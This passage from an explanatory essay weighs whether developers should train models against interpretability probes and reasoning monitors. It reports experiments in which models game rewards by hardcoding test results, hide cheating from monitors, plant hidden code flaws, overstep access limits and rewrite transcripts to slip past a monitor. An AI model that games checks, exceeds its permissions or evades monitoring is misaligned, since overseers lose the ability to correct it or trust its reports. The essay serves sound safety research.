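Bronson Schoen, whose response to Nanda appears in the same essay, is more concerned that developers will run out of ways to check a model for misbehavior. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and one who also trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. A developer who trains on all three has nothing left to check. Schoen also expects companies to treat a useful method as harmless until someone proves it isn't, which would put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

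Nanda answers that researchers can read activations with many tools. If linear probes fail, nonlinear probes may work, and so may activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Nanda adds that researchers have not yet shown that internals are useful for anything important except detecting misuse. If that is right, a ban would protect tools of uncertain value. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" interpretability methods while assessing the model's alignment.

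A tool kept out of training can still become unreliable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training only on a model's outputs can still make its written reasoning less informative, in two ways. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Safe-looking reasoning may also make a safe answer more likely, so training that rewards the answer also reinforces the reasoning. Something similar may happen to activations, since an old probe in the Countdown experiment lost some accuracy even when the training score came from a different model.

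### Is the reading easier to change than the behavior?

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) argues that whether to keep interpretability tools out of training depends on how a probe's score is used. Suppose a model attempts a task 32 times, and an accurate probe flags 16 of the attempts as cheating. Nearly all of the other 16 are honest, so a reward that favors them mostly reinforces honesty. Adding the score to the loss can instead train the model to evade the probe while still cheating, because gradient descent can rotate a single direction in the activations much more easily than it can rebuild the circuits behind cheating.

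The experiments by Fel and colleagues largely support this, although Wong and colleagues found that a reward can also shift the activations. One reason may be that the example describes only the start of training. Suppose 16 of the 32 attempts are cheating and the probe catches 15 of them. Of the 17 attempts it doesn't flag, only one, or 6%, is cheating. Suppose also that cheating always earns the reward, that honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, and that each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of attempt by its average reward. The odds that an unflagged attempt is cheating then rise by a factor of 1/0.35, or about 2.9, per round. After three rounds, cheating makes up 59% of the unflagged attempts.

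This calculation assumes that the probe always misses a certain kind of cheating. If it missed the one attempt by chance, it would usually catch the next similar attempt. That fits Wong and colleagues' finding that monitors with random errors suppressed cheating better than their accuracy suggested. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* also concedes that its argument would probably fail against a superintelligent model that reasoned about how to fool the probe.

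Byrnes proposes a stricter separation between the tool and the training, based on the human brain. People can feel bad just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system evidently responds to beliefs. In Byrnes's account, that reward changes what people want but doesn't directly change what they believe. If an AI system worked this way, a tool could read its beliefs and use them to set the reward, and no gradient would shape the beliefs in ways that mislead the tool.

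Evasion could still arise by chance, and the reward would then reinforce it, as Byrnes acknowledges in a footnote. Language models also don't store beliefs and desires in separate parts that learn differently, so developers can't apply this design to them directly. One suggestion in the comments on Byrnes's post is to let the reward change only the parameters responsible for desires, but nobody knows whether such parameters exist.

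### Do results about dishonest developers apply to honest ones?

Most experiments on saliency maps, attention weights and pictures of neurons simulate a developer who wants to mislead people. An honest company that adds a deception probe to its loss has the opposite goal, but that goal doesn't affect gradient descent, which only minimizes the loss.

A developer trying to make a network fairer could easily pick the same penalty that Dimanov and colleagues used to hide a network's use of gender, and could then produce the same misleading explanations by accident.

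However, many of these experiments prevent the network from improving the signal by changing its behavior. Anders and colleagues trained each copy to keep the original network's outputs. Pruthi and colleagues mostly chose tasks that a network could not do well without the forbidden words. When changing the behavior would raise the loss, training has to change the signal without changing the behavior. A company that trains against a deception probe wants the behavior to change, and the rest of the training loss may not penalize that change.

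The results therefore apply best to companies whose training rewards the behavior that the tool penalizes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, who studied this for written reasoning. They split the reward into one part for the final output and one for the reasoning. When the two parts conflicted, training made the reasoning harder to monitor. They predicted that unrelated parts would do no harm and that parts which supported each other would make monitoring easier.

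Reward hacking creates such a conflict, because cheating earns the task reward while the probe penalizes it. Even then, models don't always learn to evade the probe. The same essay describes *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into their code. Training these models against deception probes sometimes shifted their activations and sometimes led them to justify the cheating in their answers. They became honest when the training combined a strong probe penalty with a strong penalty on drift from the original model.

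A monitor's design can also make evasion the easiest option. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model on coding tasks against a monitor that read its reasoning but not its actions. The model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Josh Levy, whose comment the essay summarizes, suggests that an honest solution might have been easier to learn if the monitor had also seen the actions.

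Honest developers may learn more from failed attempts to mislead than from successful ones. In an Anthropic experiment that the essay also describes, researchers deliberately trained Claude Sonnet 3.7, a 2025 model, to put hidden flaws in code. When they trained it against a monitor that saw only the code, it used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the monitor also saw the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the flaws were harmless. When they trained it against both monitors at once, its reasoning didn't help it get flaws past them more often. If deliberate training couldn't defeat this combination, accidental pressure probably wouldn't either. But the experiment used only one model, and its monitors read text rather than activations.

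### Accepting or rejecting finished models

Developers could use an interpretability tool only to decide whether to keep a model. Matt MacDermott, whose argument appears in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, supposes that only 10% of training methods produce an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If misaligned models can easily learn to pass, training on the test leaves the share of aligned models at about 10%. If the developer instead discards the models that fail, nine aligned and nine misaligned models out of 100 pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned.

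The developer would have to train between five and six models, on average, to get one that passes. If the attempts are independent, a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned, no matter how many models the developer rejects first.

In practice, developers look at why a model failed and change the next one. Suppose each change makes a misaligned model 10 percentage points more likely to pass but doesn't make alignment more common. By the fifth attempt, half of misaligned models would pass. Out of 100 models trained that way, nine aligned and 45 misaligned ones would pass, so a model that passes would be aligned only 17% of the time. If the changes also fixed the cause of the misalignment, a model that passes could be much more likely to be aligned.

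An experiment in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows how much repeated feedback can help a model evade a monitor. Claude Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of reward hacking to make them harder for a monitor to detect. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold at which Anthropic would treat it as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 rewrites and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. The model did this without gradients or changes to its parameters. Anthropic does not train against this monitor, so it considers the repeated version unrealistically adversarial.

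Rejecting models also changes which ones remain. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* considers three training outcomes: an aligned model, a schemer that a monitor can detect, and a schemer that it can't. A schemer is a misaligned model that deceives its developers. If the chances of these outcomes are 60%, 30% and 10%, and the developer rejects each detectable schemer and trains a new model until the result isn't one, the chance of an aligned model rises to 60/70, or 86%, and the chance of an undetectable schemer rises to 14%.

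Training against the monitor has the same effect if it removes detectable schemers without favoring either of the other outcomes. To avoid making undetectable schemers more likely, it has to multiply the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers by at least

1 + (chance of a detectable schemer) / (chance of an aligned model)

In the example, this is 1.5. If the chance of an aligned model were 30% and the chance of a detectable schemer were 60%, it would be 3. Frequent detections are therefore a reason for more caution about training against the monitor, although they also provide more examples to train on.

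Keeping interpretability tools out of training suits a company that would never release a model it had caught scheming. For a company that would release the model anyway, training with the tools lowers the total chance of releasing a schemer from 40% to 14%.

A detector can also guide repairs. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* suggests stopping training when a measure of reward hacking starts to rise, finding the tasks that allow cheating, fixing them and restarting from an earlier checkpoint. Another option, from *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, is to describe the misbehavior in general terms and train the model on principles that rule it out. Neither method directly rewards a model for fooling the detector, but developers who repeat either one until the detector finds nothing are again selecting for models that pass.

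### Which tools should developers hold back?

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some tools in training and saving others for evaluation. This works only if the saved tools don't make the same mistakes as the ones used in training. Suppose a model gives 1,000 deceptive answers, and training eliminates the 900 that a probe detects. A second tool that also detects 90% of deceptive answers would catch 90 of the remaining 100 if its errors were independent of the probe's. If it tends to miss the same answers as the probe, it might catch only ten.

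Tools similar to the ones used in training are poor candidates to hold back. Training against a probe at one layer made old probes at other layers less accurate, and a single penalty misled six explanation methods. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests checking for this by building several different monitors, training against some of them and seeing how well the others still work. It adds that a good result might not carry over to untested situations.

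A commenter on that post doubts that developers have enough independent tools and recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible. The commenter also argues that companies have an incentive to declare success, and that outsiders will find it much harder to prove them wrong once the most obvious measuring tool has stopped working. The post's author replies that training can still be reasonable for frequent problems that do little harm individually, such as deliberate underperformance. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* likewise favors training against careless work and reward hacking more than against scheming, and says developers should probably not deploy a model they catch scheming.

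Another proposed rule is to train against a frozen probe and fit a new one afterward. Nanda expects that regularly updating the probe during training would probably make the training more effective, but worries that it would produce models that are hard to probe at all. The experiments support the expectation that updating makes training more effective. Updating also made a small network hard to probe, but it did not have this effect on language models after short training runs.

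A new probe can't show whether the model's behavior has improved, so developers need to measure behavior separately, with tests they haven't trained on, and read some of the model's answers.

All these rules depend on someone being able to check whether a tool works. People can label a response as toxic by reading it, but to label one as deceptive they need to know whether the model believed what it wrote, which the text alone may not show. Researchers can avoid this problem by instructing models to lie, but a probe may then detect signs of the instruction and, like the one Libon and colleagues tested, do much worse on other lies.

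Probes are attractive because developers can use them without understanding how a model works. If checking a probe requires that understanding, the developer has only postponed the work of gaining it. This objection is weaker when the model's behavior provides enough evidence to check the probe. The MASK benchmark, for example, requires no theory of a model's internals. But it works only for beliefs that a model reports when asked, and a model that conceals a goal might not report it.

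### What companies say they do

In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train against monitors that read written reasoning or activations, with two exceptions, both involving written reasoning. Filters with access to earlier models' reasoning screened some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error caused reasoning to be graded, as described earlier. Anthropic also acknowledges an indirect influence. Early in training, the model learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

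Anthropic does act on what its monitors and audits find. After Claude Mythos Preview showed concerning behavior during early internal use, the company added training tasks that penalized actions such as gaining unauthorized access or destructively cleaning up files. These tasks gave no reward for completing the work, because that might have encouraged the model to do the same things more covertly.

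To limit overfitting, Anthropic uses three separate sets of data. Its monitors and audits serve as a final test that researchers neither train on nor use to refine a fix. When this test reveals a problem, researchers build a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and try out fixes on that. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Anthropic also leaves alone some problems whose causes it has not studied enough, such as models reporting suspected wrongdoing on their own initiative. The final test still influences training because its results determine which problems researchers work on, but it does so much less than a gradient or a reward would.

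Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental penalty in one of its training runs as an example of why. In 2025, OpenAI similarly proposed training only against monitors that can't see the reasoning. Both policies cover written reasoning, while Anthropic's statement also covers activations.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to use interpretability to guide training. It compares current training to a very expensive lottery ticket because developers can't predict how their choices of data and objectives will affect the model. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) describes the plan as an instance of the forbidden technique. One possible defense is that Goodfire would split the gradient into meaningful components and choose which to apply. One objection to this defense is that splitting the gradient would help only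 if people could correctly interpret every component, since training pressure would otherwise go into the parts they don't understand.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer, but its own researchers, Fel and colleagues, have since published evidence on both sides.
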